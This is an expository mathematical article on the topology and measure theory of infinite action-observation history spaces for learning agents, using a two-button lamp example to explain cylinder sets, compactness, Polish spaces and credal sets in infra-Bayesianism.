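# Topology and measure theory on infinite history spaces for learning agents

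## Agents, infinite histories and why beliefs about them need topology

Learning theory studies how an agent, meaning any system that acts and receives information in return, can learn to act well in an environment it does not fully know. In the general form of the theory, the agent alternates between acting and observing forever, so its initial belief is about infinite sequences of actions and observations. There are too many such sequences to define this belief by giving each one a probability and adding them up. Measure theory instead assigns probabilities to sets of sequences, and topology makes precise when two sequences, beliefs or plans are close. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent's belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, relies on both more than ordinary Bayesian theory does because it has to work with these sets.

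### A two-button agent

Suppose an agent has two buttons and a lamp. At each step, starting from step 0, it presses the left button (L) or the right button (R), and the lamp then lights (1) or stays dark (0). The set of actions is A = {L, R} and the set of observations is O = {0, 1}, so each step yields one of four action–observation pairs: L0, L1, R0 or R1. A *history* is a finite sequence of such pairs, for instance L1 L1 L0. There are 4^n histories of length n. A *destiny* is a countably infinite sequence of pairs, and the set of all destinies is the *history space*, (A×O)^ω.

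A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a distribution over it, after each history. "Always press L" is a policy, and so is "press L until the lamp first stays dark, then press R forever". An *environment* is a rule that gives a distribution over the next observation after each history and action. In the environment μ₁, the lamp lights with probability 0.8 after L and 0.5 after R, whatever happened before. In μ₂, the probabilities are 0.5 after L and 0.8 after R. In other environments, the distribution can depend on earlier events. For example, a button might work only if the agent did not press it last time.

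A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Under "always L" in μ₁, the history L1 L1 L0 has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If the agent tosses a fair coin before each press, the same history has probability 0.128 / 8 = 0.016.

A utility function represents the agent's preferences by assigning a number to each destiny. The usual choice is a discounted sum, (1−γ)(o₀ + γo₁ + γ²o₂ + …), where oₜ is 1 if the lamp lights at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes each later step count less, and the factor 1−γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. "Always L" then has expected utility 0.8 in μ₁ and 0.5 in μ₂. An agent that does not know which environment it faces can hold a *prior*, a probability for each. Starting from one half each, observing L1 once raises the probability of μ₁ to 0.4 /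 (0.4 + 0.25), or about 0.62.

### Why the sequences do not end

A theorist could also limit histories to T steps, as Appel and Kosoy (2025) do in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. This makes beliefs simpler to represent. With two buttons and a lamp, a belief about T steps under a given policy is a list of 4^T numbers. But T is hard to choose. Hutter (2006) notes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that an agent's lifespan may not be known in advance, which makes the limit of ever longer lifespans the natural choice. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) treats the horizon as the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI, a model of an ideal agent whose prior covers all computable environments. Discounting mostly hides the problem, because it still sets an effective horizon, and for every effective horizon some task needs a longer one. With γ = 0.99, for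 example, half of the total weight falls on the first 69 steps.

Infinite sequences also suit the definition of learning, because a single space of infinite histories covers every horizon. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, equates learning which hypothesis is true with converging to optimal behaviour for that hypothesis. Suppose the two-button agent presses the worse button for 100 steps, then always presses the better one. It loses 0.3 × (1 − γ^100) relative to an agent that knew the environment from the start. This loss is 0.19 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.003 at γ = 0.9999, and it vanishes as γ approaches 1. The argument fails if one wrong press can spoil everything that follows. Finite-horizon theory has a similar limit. For two classes of problem, Appel and Kosoy bound the total shortfall over T steps by a quantity that grows roughly as √T, so the shortfall per step goes to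 zero as T grows.

The history space is uncountable. Given any list of destinies, one can build another that differs from the first at step 0, from the second at step 1, and so on, so no list contains them all. A single destiny also usually has probability zero. Under "always L" in μ₁, the first n steps of any particular destiny have probability at most 0.8^n, which is about 0.000014 at n = 50 and tends to 0 as n grows. The same holds in μ₂. A table of the probabilities of single destinies would contain only zeros for both environments, so the agent could not use it to tell them apart.

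### Measures, open sets and compactness

Measure theory avoids this problem by assigning probabilities to sets. A *σ-algebra* is a collection of sets, called events, that have a probability. It contains the whole space, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any countable family of its members. A *measure* assigns each event a nonnegative number, and the number for a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their numbers. A probability measure assigns 1 to the whole space. The basic events on the history space are the *cylinder sets*, each consisting of all destinies that begin with a given history. The 0.128 above is the measure of one cylinder set. The σ-algebra they generate also contains events that can't be decided from any finite history, such as "the lamp lights infinitely often".

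A *metric* is a distance function that is symmetric, is zero only between a point and itself, and never makes a route through a third point shorter than the direct distance. Two destinies that first differ at step t usually get the distance γ^t, so destinies that agree for longer are closer. A set is *open* if each of its points is the center of some ball of positive radius that lies inside the set. The open sets together form the *topology*, which determines which sequences converge and to what, but not the exact distances. More generally, a topology is any collection of sets that contains the empty set, the whole space, all unions of its members and all finite intersections of them.

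A function is *continuous* if we can keep the change in its output as small as we like by making the change in its input small enough. The discounted lamp utility is continuous, since two destinies that agree on their first n steps differ in utility by at most γ^n. A utility that is 1 if the lamp lights infinitely often and 0 otherwise is continuous nowhere, because every finite history can be extended both to a destiny where the lamp lights infinitely often and to one where it doesn't.

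A space is *compact* if every family of open sets that covers it has a finite subfamily that also covers it. Equivalently, for a metric space, every sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes its endpoints but not if it excludes them, because the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … then converges to 0, which is outside the interval. Optimisation relies on compactness because a continuous real-valued function on a nonempty compact space always attains its maximum and minimum.

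*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example where no optimal policy exists because the utility is discontinuous. The example carries over to the two buttons. Suppose that rewards are not discounted and that only the first press of R is rewarded, with 1 − 1/n if it is the agent's n-th press overall. Waiting until the tenth press gives a reward of 0.9, and waiting until the hundredth gives 0.99. Waiting one more press always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets 0. As n grows, the policies "first R at press n" converge to "never R" while their utilities converge to 1, so the utility is discontinuous at "never R", where the optimum should be. For continuous utilities, Wyeth and Hutter use the compactness of the space to show that an optimal policy exists.

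Beliefs need a notion of closeness too, and here the choice is less obvious. If we change μ₁ slightly, so that the lamp lights after L with probability 0.81 instead of 0.80, the expected utility of "always L" rises only from 0.80 to 0.81. But the event "in the long run the lamp lights 80% of the time" has probability 1 under the old belief and 0 under the new one. The two beliefs are therefore as far apart as possible in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Weak convergence compares only the expectations of bounded continuous functions, and in that sense the new belief converges to the old one as the new probability approaches 0.80. This weaker notion is enough for an agent whose utility is continuous, but not for one that cares about long-run frequencies in themselves.

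### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

So far the agent has assumed that either μ₁ or μ₂ is true. Learning theorists use the term *realizability* for the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses. If there are countably many hypotheses and the prior gives the true one positive probability, the prior has a "grain of truth". A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then guarantees that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the policy it actually follows, as Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*.

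Gelb's coin-flip examples show what can happen without it. In terms of the lamp, suppose the agent always presses L and assumes that the lamp lights with a fixed unknown probability, with every value equally likely. After s lights in n steps, it predicts a light with probability (s+1)/(n+2), by Laplace's rule of succession. If the lamp actually alternates between lit and dark at every step, the prediction settles at 1/2, which is wrong but tolerable. Suppose instead that the lamp is lit for one step, dark for two, lit for four, dark for eight, and so on. After seven steps the agent has seen five lights and predicts another with probability 2/3, just before eight dark steps. After fifteen steps its prediction has fallen to about 0.35, and sixteen lit steps follow. The prediction swings like this forever, and each time it stays wrong for longer.

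A richer set of hypotheses could include that particular pattern, but it could hardly include the world. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to run than the agent itself, and a world that contains the agent is not. Kosoy said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that "the agent just is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Other agents add to the problem, because if Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, the simulation never finishes.

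A commenter on Gelb's post questions how much follows from this. Suppose an unknown function takes a graph and returns either the size of its largest clique (vertices all joined to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (vertices none of which are joined). Both are infeasible to compute in general, but a learner that can choose its own graphs needs only one query to tell them apart, because a fully connected graph on n vertices gives n in the first case and 1 in the second. A learner can therefore identify a hypothesis it cannot simulate. Someone replied in the same thread that this is true but such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that a class of hypotheses could be possible to write down, feasible to learn and also contain an exact description of the universe. The reply seems the better argument, though it makes non-realizability a fact about any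 practical agent, not a theorem about all agents.

The infra-Bayesian response is to let a hypothesis be incomplete. In Kosoy's example, the world is a sequence of bits, and the hypothesis fixes every second bit at 0 and leaves the others open; they may even be uncomputable. For the two-button agent, the analogous hypothesis is "the lamp stays dark at every even step", represented by the set of all distributions that give this event probability 1. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked why a Bayesian could not average over such a set. Kosoy answered that the average is again a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about steps where the agent has no grounds for any.

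A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Its expectation for a utility function is the lowest expectation under any of its members. Under the *maximin rule*, the agent chooses the policy for which this worst case is highest. Suppose R lights the lamp with probability 0.5, while for L the agent knows only that the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.9 and may change from step to step. "Always L" then guarantees 0.3 and "always R" guarantees 0.5, so the agent chooses R. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the interval expects 0.6 from L and therefore prefers L.

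Wyeth and Hutter rightly remark that representing ignorance by sets does not in itself justify pessimism. Part of the defence of pessimism is that the agent holds many hypotheses at once, some sharper than others. For example, it might also hold the hypothesis that L lights the lamp with probability between 0.7 and 0.9. If it learns both this hypothesis and the vaguer one, it will earn about 0.7 per step or more whenever the sharper one is true, even though the vaguer one is true as well. Appel and Kosoy point out that, in general, low regret on every hypothesis secures roughly the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers. The agent's pessimism is then limited to what it has not learned.

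### Infra-Bayesianism and the question about its tools

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built the theory on imprecise probability, an older field that already used convex sets of distributions. Their first post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, appeared in August 2020. It credits Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel, who writes as Diffractor, with writing them up and fleshing out the proofs. The 2020 posts soon go beyond credal sets to more general objects, infradistributions, which are needed for consistent updating. Kosoy and Appel later added a note advising newcomers not to start with these posts, because the notation is obsolete, and recommending Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which stays with credal sets until its fifth and last part.

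Some infra-Bayesian agents hardly need topology. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, programmed the first one for problems with finitely many outcomes. They store a belief as a finite list of extreme points, as one might store a polygon by its corners, and a finite list always has a worst member. On infinite histories a worst member may not exist, so the theory uses compactness, weak convergence and closed sets to guarantee one. Which of these tools express claims about what an agent believes and wants, and which are needed only for the proofs?

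Whether requiring a credal set to be closed changes the worst case can depend on the utility function. Suppose the agent is certain that the lamp will light exactly once but has no idea when. Its set of distributions contains "the lamp lights at step n" for every n, together with all mixtures of these. As n grows, these distributions converge weakly to "the lamp never lights", so a closed credal set must contain that limit too. For the discounted lamp utility, the worst case is 0 either way, and adding the limit only ensures that some distribution attains it. For a utility of 1 if the lamp ever lights and 0 otherwise, adding the limit lowers the worst case from 1 to 0, even though the agent was certain that the lamp would light.

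## The space of infinite histories and its topology

In the usual topology, destinies in which the lamp first lights at later and later steps converge to one in which it never lights. This topology also makes the history space compact whenever A and O are finite. Both are finite until the last part, where O becomes infinite.

### The product topology and its cylinder sets

The history space is a product of infinitely many copies of A×O, one for each step. Each copy has the *discrete* topology, in which every subset is open. In the *product topology* on the whole space, a basic open set restricts finitely many steps and leaves the others free, and the open sets are the unions of basic open sets. For example, the set of histories in which the lamp lights at step 2 is a basic open set. It allows all 16 possibilities for the first two pairs and two of the four pairs at step 2, so it is the union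 of 32 of the 64 cylinder sets for histories of length 3. Every basic open set similarly splits into cylinder sets that fix every pair up to and including its last restricted step, so the cylinder sets generate the topology.

A sequence of destinies converges to h in this topology if, at each step, all but finitely many of its members agree with h. No member has to agree with h at every step.

If open sets could restrict infinitely many steps, we would get the *box topology* instead. An open set could then fix the pair at every step and contain just one destiny. Since unions of open sets are open, every set of destinies would be open. Every utility function would therefore be continuous, but the space would not be compact, because the single-destiny sets would cover it and no finite number of them would.

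### The metric γ^t

The metric d(h,h′) = γ^t, where t is the index of the first step at which h and h′ differ, gives the product topology again. If x agrees with y for the first m steps and y agrees with z for the first k steps, then x agrees with z for at least the smaller of m and k steps. So d(x,z) is at most the larger of d(x,y) and d(y,z), which is stronger than the triangle inequality.

The open ball of radius r around h contains every h′ with γ^t < r. Let n be the least whole number with γ^n < r. Then h′ lies in the ball exactly when t ≥ n, which means that h′ begins with the same n pairs as h, so the ball is a cylinder set. For example, with γ = 0.9 and r = 0.5, n is 7, because 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48. Conversely, the cylinder set of a history of length n is the ball of radius γ^(n−1) around any of its destinies. Every point of a ball is therefore a center of it,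 and two balls are either disjoint or nested.

Each finite history has one cylinder set, and we can list the histories by length, so there are countably many cylinder sets, with 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 for lengths up to 3. Each cylinder set is *clopen*, meaning both open and closed. It is closed because its complement is the union of the other cylinder sets of the same length, which are open. For L1 L1 L0, the complement is the union of 63 cylinder sets.

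Changing γ changes the radii of the balls but not the balls themselves, so every γ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same topology. The value still matters for claims about distances, such as whether a function is *Lipschitz*, meaning that its change is never more than a fixed multiple of the distance. Suppose the metric uses 0.5 while the agent discounts the lamp's light at 0.9. Two destinies that first differ at step n are 0.5^n apart, but their utilities can differ by 0.9^n, which is 1.8^n times the distance. This ratio has no upper bound as n grows, so the utility is continuous but not Lipschitz. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the third of the original infra-Bayesian posts, avoids the mismatch by using the same γ for discounting and for distances between destinies and between policies.

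Topologists call this space *Cantor space*. If we write L0, L1, R0 and R1 as 00, 01, 10 and 11, each destiny becomes an infinite string of bits, and a similar recoding works for any finite A and O with at least two pairs. Reading these strings as binary fractions between 0 and 1 would give some different destinies the same number. For example, 0111… and 1000… both represent one half, but the corresponding destinies differ in the agent's first press.

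### Two proofs of compactness

By Tychonoff's theorem, any product of compact spaces is compact in the product topology. A finite set is compact because a cover never needs more than one open set per point, so the history space, as a product of finite sets, is compact too. This proof is short but doesn't show how to find a limit.

The second proof constructs a convergent subsequence of any sequence of destinies. There are only four possible first pairs, so infinitely many members of the sequence begin with the same pair, p₀. Infinitely many of those share a second pair, p₁, and so on. These pairs define a destiny p = p₀p₁p₂…, and for every k, infinitely many members of the original sequence agree with p for the first k steps. We can therefore pick a member that agrees with p for one step, a later member that agrees for two, and so on. The k-th pick is within γ^k of p, so the picks form a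 subsequence that converges to p.

The main combinatorial step in this proof is Kőnig's lemma, which states that an infinite tree whose nodes each have finitely many branches contains an infinite path. The number of branches can vary from node to node, so the proof also covers the setting of *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, where the available actions and observations may depend on the history so far but are always finite in number.

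Suppose an agent experiments until its history meets some condition, and every destiny eventually meets that condition. Compactness then implies that the agent always stops within some fixed number of steps. The cylinder sets of the histories at which it stops cover the whole space, so finitely many of them also cover it, and the longest of the corresponding histories gives the bound. The rule "stop when the lamp first lights" has no such bound because the agent never stops on a destiny where the lamp stays dark.

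The clopen sets are exactly the events that the first n steps always determine, for some fixed n. A clopen set is open, so it is a union of cylinder sets. It is also a closed subset of a compact space, so it is compact, and finitely many of those cylinder sets cover it.

### Events that no fixed number of steps settles

An event is open if, whenever it occurs, some finite history confirms it. "Some observation is 1" is open, since the history up to the first light confirms it. It is not a cylinder set, because every cylinder set smaller than the whole space fixes the first pair. This event contains destinies that begin with L1 and others that begin with R1, and it is smaller than the whole space because it excludes those where the lamp stays dark. It is not closed either, because destinies in which the lamp lights only at step n converge, as n grows, to a destiny outside it. Its complement,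 "the lamp never lights", is closed but not open, because a finite history can refute it but never confirm it.

The event "infinitely many observations are 1" is neither open nor closed. Every finite history can be continued with infinitely many 1s or with only finitely many, so no cylinder set lies inside the event or inside its complement. The event belongs to the σ-algebra because it is the intersection, over all k, of the open events "some observation after step k is 1".

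This is a *tail event*, meaning that changing finitely many steps cannot affect whether it occurs. Wyeth and Hutter focus on cylinder sets partly because there is often no optimal policy for bringing about a tail event. One exception occurs in μ₁, where either button lights the lamp with probability at least 0.5. The lamp therefore lights infinitely often with probability 1 under every policy, so every policy is optimal for this event.

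### Approximating continuous functions at finite depth

Every continuous real function f on the history space is a uniform limit of functions that depend on only finitely many steps. To prove this, fix ε > 0. By continuity, each destiny lies in a cylinder set on which any two values of f differ by less than ε. By compactness, finitely many of these sets cover the space. Let N be the length of the longest history defining a set in this finite cover. Two destinies that agree for N steps then lie in the same set of the cover, so their values of f differ by less than ε.

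Let f_N(h) be the value of f at the destiny that copies the first N pairs of h and continues with L0 forever. This function depends only on the first N steps, takes at most 4^N different values and is within ε of f everywhere. Conversely, any uniform limit of functions that each depend on finitely many steps is continuous, because each of those functions is continuous and uniform limits preserve continuity. For the discounted lamp utility, f_N is the sum of the first N terms, and its error is at most γ^N. Bringing this bound below 0.01 takes 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

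Wyeth and Hutter define continuity directly through cylinder sets. At each destiny h, they take the infimum and supremum of f over all destinies that share h's first n pairs, and require both to converge to f(h) as n grows. For example, let f be 1 if some observation is 1 and 0 otherwise. If h contains a 1, the infimum and supremum are both 1 once n is large enough to include it, so f is continuous at h. If h contains no 1, the infimum is 0 and the supremum is 1 for every n, so f is discontinuous at h.

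The infimum also gives an approximation from below. For "some observation is 1", the infimum is the function "the lamp has lit within n steps". At each destiny, this function reaches the correct value once n is large enough. But the convergence is not uniform, since for every n there is a destiny in which the lamp first lights just after step n, where the error is 1.

### The space of policies

Suppose for now that a deterministic policy has to give one action after every history, including those it could never produce itself. A policy is then a point in a product with one copy of A for each history, and this product is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. For randomised policies, the set of distributions over A replaces A. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to decision problems with uncertain transition probabilities, uses this product. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent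 SA-MDPs* (2026), which concerns games against an adversary who distorts what the agent sees, adds that a metric can describe the product's topology. This is because there are countably many histories and each action probability is between 0 and 1, so the policies sit inside a countable product of copies of [0, 1].

Policies converge in this topology if their action probabilities converge at each fixed history. For deterministic policies, this means for every T they eventually agree with the limit at all histories shorter than T. For a randomised example, let πₙ press R with probability 1/n at every step and L otherwise. These policies converge to "always L". In μ₁ their expected utility is 0.8 − 0.3/n, which converges to 0.8, the value of "always L". Yet the probability of ever pressing R is 1 under each πₙ and 0 under the limit. The event "the agent presses R at some point" is open but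 not closed, so its indicator function is not continuous.

The expected utility converges here because the utility is continuous. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* points out that the expected utility over the first N steps is a polynomial in finitely many action probabilities, so it converges when they do. *Proof Section to An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, which proves that an optimal policy exists in a known environment, handles the later steps with the dominated convergence theorem, a standard result on limits of expectations. This leaves a gap, because the theorem gives a suitable N for each policy separately, but the proof needs one N for the whole sequence. The uniform approximation above fills the gap, since the steps after the first N contribute at most γ^N to the normalised loss on every destiny, and therefore at most γ^N in expectation under every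 policy.

#### Why policies form a quotient

A policy defined on all histories contains information that never affects what the agent does. For example, "always L" would have to specify an action after R1, a history it can't produce. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* therefore defines a policy only at histories consistent with the policy's earlier actions.

The difference is already large for three presses. The two-button agent has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories of length at most 2, so 2^21 = 2,097,152 functions map these histories to actions. A single policy can reach only 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 of the histories, one for each sequence of observations. The functions therefore produce only 2^7 = 128 different behaviours, each shared by 2^14 = 16,384 functions.

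Gelb's introduction to credal sets described the policies as a subset of the full product. A reader commented that a partial function is not a point of that product, and suggested treating two full functions as the same policy when they agree at every history consistent with that policy. The correction was accepted in a reply, so the policies form a *quotient* of the product, a space whose points are classes of points in the product. The quotient is still compact because it is a continuous image of a compact space.

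Policies can also be described more concretely. *Constrained Gradient Equilibrium* (2026) studies a learner facing an adversary over blocks of several rounds. There, a deterministic policy is a function of the adversary's past outcomes alone, because these and the policy together determine the learner's past actions. The same description works over infinitely many steps. A policy for the two-button agent is then a choice of L or R after each finite sequence of observations, and the space of policies is again a product of copies of A, but with far fewer copies.

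We can also recover a subspace by adding an "undefined" symbol to A. Whether a policy should be undefined at a history depends only on its actions at the finitely many earlier points of that history, so the valid policies form a closed subset of the enlarged product. This version can also represent the *partial policies* of *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, which may stop specifying actions. The distance between two partial policies is γ^t, where t is the length of the shortest history at which they choose different actions or only one of them is defined. Cutting a policy off after n steps gives a *policy stub*, and these stubs converge to the policy as n grows.

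There are uncountably many deterministic policies, even if we count policies that behave alike as one. *Proof Section to An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* treats the distributions they produce as a countable set and writes a randomised policy as a weighted sum over it. This fails for an agent that tosses a fair coin before every press, because each deterministic policy then has weight zero, so an integral has to replace the sum.

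### What breaks when there are infinitely many observations

Suppose the lamp is replaced by a counter that can show any natural number, so that O = {0, 1, 2, …} with the discrete topology. Consider the destinies

L0 L0 L0 …, L1 L0 L0 …, L2 L0 L0 …, L3 L0 L0 …

Any two of these histories differ at step 0, so they are at distance 1 and no subsequence converges. The second compactness proof fails at its first step because no first pair has to occur infinitely often.

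Continuous functions may also have no maximum. For example, the utility 1 − 1/(n+1), where n is the first observation, is continuous because it depends on a single step, but it approaches 1 without reaching it. There may also be no upper bound on when an agent stops, even if it stops on every destiny. An agent that reads n at step 0 and then waits n steps before stopping is an example.

Some bounded continuous functions can't be uniformly approximated by functions of finitely many steps. Let n be the first observation, and let f be 1 if the observation at step n+1 is 0, and 0 otherwise. Then f is continuous because the first n+2 steps determine its value. But any function of only the first N steps takes the same value on two destinies that begin with the observation N and first differ at step N+1, where one has a 0 and the other does not. Since f is 1 on one of these destinies and 0 on the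 other, the approximation must be off by at least 1/2 on one of them.

The space of deterministic policies remains compact, since Tychonoff's theorem requires only that A be finite, but the metric γ^t no longer induces the product topology. Let πₙ be the policy that presses L first, then presses R forever if the first observation was n or more, and L forever otherwise. At each fixed history, πₙ agrees with "always L" for all large enough n, so the policies converge to "always L" in the product topology. In the metric, they remain at distance γ from it, because each πₙ differs from "always L" after some history of length 1.

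This particularly affects worst-case reasoning. Let the utility be the discounted share of steps at which the agent presses L. In any single environment, the probability that the first observation is n or more tends to 0, so the expected utility of πₙ converges to 1. If a hypothesis leaves the first observation open, the worst case for every πₙ is that the agent presses L once and R from then on, which gives utility 1 − γ. The worst-case utility therefore jumps from 1 − γ for every πₙ to 1 for the limit policy "always L", even though expected utility is continuous in each environment.

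## Polish and standard Borel spaces for continuous observations

Suppose the agent reads a thermometer, so that O is the set of real numbers. If the reading has normally distributed noise, even a history of length 1 has probability zero, so an environment has to assign probabilities to sets of readings, such as "between 20 and 21 degrees". The metric γ^t is also unsuitable, because two destinies that begin with readings of 20 and 20.001 degrees are at distance 1, the same as two that begin with 20 and 90.

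*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), a paper on whether general intelligence has a coherent definition, allows observations to be tokens or vectors of sensor readings. It assumes only that the set of observations O and the set of actions A are *measurable spaces*, meaning that each has a σ-algebra. This is enough to define an environment, but a σ-algebra doesn't determine which readings are close, and some useful theorems fail for badly behaved σ-algebras. Polish spaces avoid both problems.

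### Polish spaces

A topological space is *separable* if it has a countable subset that is dense, meaning it has members arbitrarily close to every point. A metric space is *complete* if every Cauchy sequence (one whose members eventually stay arbitrarily close to one another) converges to a point of the space. A *Polish space* is a separable topological space whose topology comes from some complete metric. The real line is Polish because the rationals are dense in it and its usual metric is complete.

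The definition requires only that some complete metric induces the topology, because two metrics can induce the same topology even if only one of them is complete. Pain, in *Convergence of probability measures and limit theorems*, gives the example of |arctan x − arctan y|, which induces the usual topology on the real line. Under this metric, 1, 2, 3, … is a Cauchy sequence without a limit. Tserunyan (2022), in *Introduction to Descriptive Set Theory*, prefers not to fix a metric, so that a proof can use whichever metric is convenient.

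Separability means that every observation can be rounded, to any accuracy, to a point in a fixed countable set. Every open set is therefore a union of balls from one countable family, so countably many basic events generate all the others. Completeness ensures that every Cauchy sequence of approximations converges to a point in the space. Together, the two properties make every probability distribution on the space tight, meaning that compact sets can hold probability arbitrarily close to 1. Separability gives finitely many small balls that hold this much probability, and completeness then yields a compact set that does the same.

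Every countable set with the discrete topology is Polish, and so is every compact metric space. For a sensor that returns a waveform, we can use the space of continuous functions on [0, 1], where the distance between two functions is the largest absolute difference between their values at any point. This space is also Polish, because it is complete and the polynomials with rational coefficients form a countable dense subset.

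If the waveforms can be discontinuous, the space of waveforms is not separable. For each t between 0 and 1, there is a signal that is 1 up to time t and 0 afterwards. Any two of these signals are at distance 1, so the balls of radius 1/2 around them are disjoint. Since there are uncountably many such balls, no countable set can have a member in each. The rationals are separable but not Polish, because no complete metric gives their usual topology. Tserunyan proves that a subset of a Polish space is Polish exactly when it is a countable intersection of open sets. The irrationals are such an intersection, but the rationals are not.

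### Products, open subsets and distributions

If A and O are Polish, the history space is Polish too. We can cap the distance at each step at 1 without changing the topology or losing completeness. The distance between two destinies is then (1−γ) times the sum over t of γ^t times their capped distance at step t. A Cauchy sequence of destinies is Cauchy at every step, so it has a limit at every step, and the sequence converges to the destiny made up of these limits. The space also has a countable dense subset, consisting of the destinies that use pairs from a countable dense subset of A×O for finitely many steps and then repeat one fixed pair forever. If two destinies have the same actions but their readings differ by 0.01 degrees at every step, the distance between them is 0.01.

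An open subset of a Polish space is also Polish, although it may need a new metric. Let r(x) be the distance from x to the complement of the subset, and add |1/r(x) − 1/r(y)| to the old distance between x and y. For example, in the open interval (0, 1), the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … is Cauchy under the old distance but has no limit. Its values of 1/r are 2, 3, 4, …, so under the new distance its members are more than 1 apart and the sequence is not Cauchy. Infra-Bayesian updating uses the fact that open subsets are Polish, because the points where a continuous likelihood function is positive form an open set.

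The set ΔX of probability distributions on a Polish space X is Polish in the topology of weak convergence. One suitable metric is the *Lévy–Prokhorov distance*. Two distributions are within ε of each other if, for every event B, the probability either gives to B is at most ε more than the probability the other gives to the set of points within ε of B. If one thermometer always shows 20 and another always shows 20.01, the distributions of their readings are 0.01 apart in this metric, but their total variation distance is 1.

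To show that ΔX is separable, Pain covers X with countably many balls of radius ε, centered at points of a countable dense subset, and keeps finitely many that hold all but ε of the probability. Moving the probability in each ball to its center and rounding to rational weights gives a distribution within 3ε of the original. There are only countably many such distributions. ΔX is complete because every Cauchy sequence of distributions is tight, so by Prokhorov's theorem it has a convergent subsequence, and a Cauchy sequence with a convergent subsequence converges. Under total variation distance, ΔX would not be separable for the thermometer, because the uncountably many point masses at real numbers are all at distance 1 from each other.

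### The isomorphism theorem

The *Borel σ-algebra* of a topological space is the smallest σ-algebra containing its open sets. A *standard Borel space* is a set with a σ-algebra that is the Borel σ-algebra of some Polish topology. The σ-algebra is part of the structure, but the topology is not. For example, the rationals are a standard Borel space even though their usual topology is not Polish, because every subset of the rationals is Borel and the discrete topology, which is Polish, gives the same σ-algebra.

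By the Borel isomorphism theorem, any two uncountable standard Borel spaces have a bijection between them that is measurable in both directions, so each is measurably the same as [0, 1]. Tserunyan's proof first encodes points as strings of bits. For the thermometer, we can list the open intervals with rational endpoints and set the n-th bit to 1 if the reading lies in the n-th interval. This map into Cantor space is measurable, and it is injective because different readings get different strings. Every uncountable Polish space contains a copy of Cantor space, which gives an injection in the other direction. The Schröder–Bernstein construction combines the two injections into a bijection.

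Measurability therefore does not distinguish a thermometer from a camera with a million real-valued pixels, but topology does. One way to combine two readings between 0 and 1 into a single number is to interleave their decimal digits. The pair (0.499, 0.000) becomes 0.409090 and (0.500, 0.000) becomes 0.500000, so a change of 0.001 in one reading changes the result by about 0.09. Adding more 9s to 0.499 brings the two pairs as close as we like, but the combined numbers stay about 0.09 apart.

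For any Borel event in a Polish space, there is a finer Polish topology with the same Borel sets in which the event is clopen. In the two-button example, such a topology would make the utility "1 if the lamp lights infinitely often, 0 otherwise" continuous. But, as with the box topology, the history space would no longer be compact. A continuous bijection from a compact space to a metric space has a continuous inverse, so a compact topology can't be strictly finer than the original.

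### What needs only measurable structure

An environment is a *kernel*, a map that assigns a distribution over O to each history and action so that the probability of each event is a measurable function of the history and action. This definition is equivalent to defining a kernel as a Borel map into ΔO with the weak topology, even though it doesn't involve open sets. *The Lévy-Prokhorov Metric* (Hirata, 2024) gives a computer-checked proof of the main fact behind this equivalence, which is that the metric's Borel σ-algebra is the smallest one that makes the probability of each event a measurable function of the distribution.

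Standard Borel structure is therefore enough to define kernels and the events on the history space, and it guarantees that regular conditional distributions exist. An agent may still have no best action. Suppose the agent sets a heater to a power a between 0 and 1. The reading equals a when a < 1, but at a = 1 a fuse blows and the reading is 0. The kernel is measurable, the set of actions is compact and the utility, which is the reading itself, is continuous. Yet no action is best, since every power below 1 is worse than a slightly higher one. This can happen because the kernel is not continuous at a = 1.

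### Choosing a best action after every history

An agent that plans backwards chooses the best action after each history, given how it will act later. Suppose it has two buttons, L and R, whose expected utilities are measurable functions of the history. Then the histories where L is at least as good form a measurable set, so pressing L there and R elsewhere is a measurable policy. With uncountably many actions, the resulting policy may not be measurable, and its expected utility may then be undefined.

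Bertsekas (2012), in *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming*, illustrates the problem with a two-stage example. A controller in state x₀ chooses u₀, observes a random new state x₁, and then chooses u₁. All four variables are real numbers, and the goal is to minimize the expected value of g(x₁, u₁). Planning backwards means finding J₁(x₁), the infimum of g(x₁, u₁) over u₁, and then averaging J₁ over x₁. But J₁ may not be Borel measurable even if g is. J₁(x) is below c exactly when some u has g(x, u) < c, so the set of such x is the projection of a Borel set in the plane onto the x-axis, and such projections are not always Borel.

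Let B be such a set in the unit square, and let g be 0 on B and 1 elsewhere. (Bertsekas makes g equal to 1 on B, which gives the intended example for a supremum but not for an infimum.) For every x in the projection of B, some action makes g equal to 0. But no Borel policy φ selects such an action for every x in the projection. If one did, the projection would equal the set of x for which (x, φ(x)) is in B, so it would be Borel.

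#### Universally measurable policies

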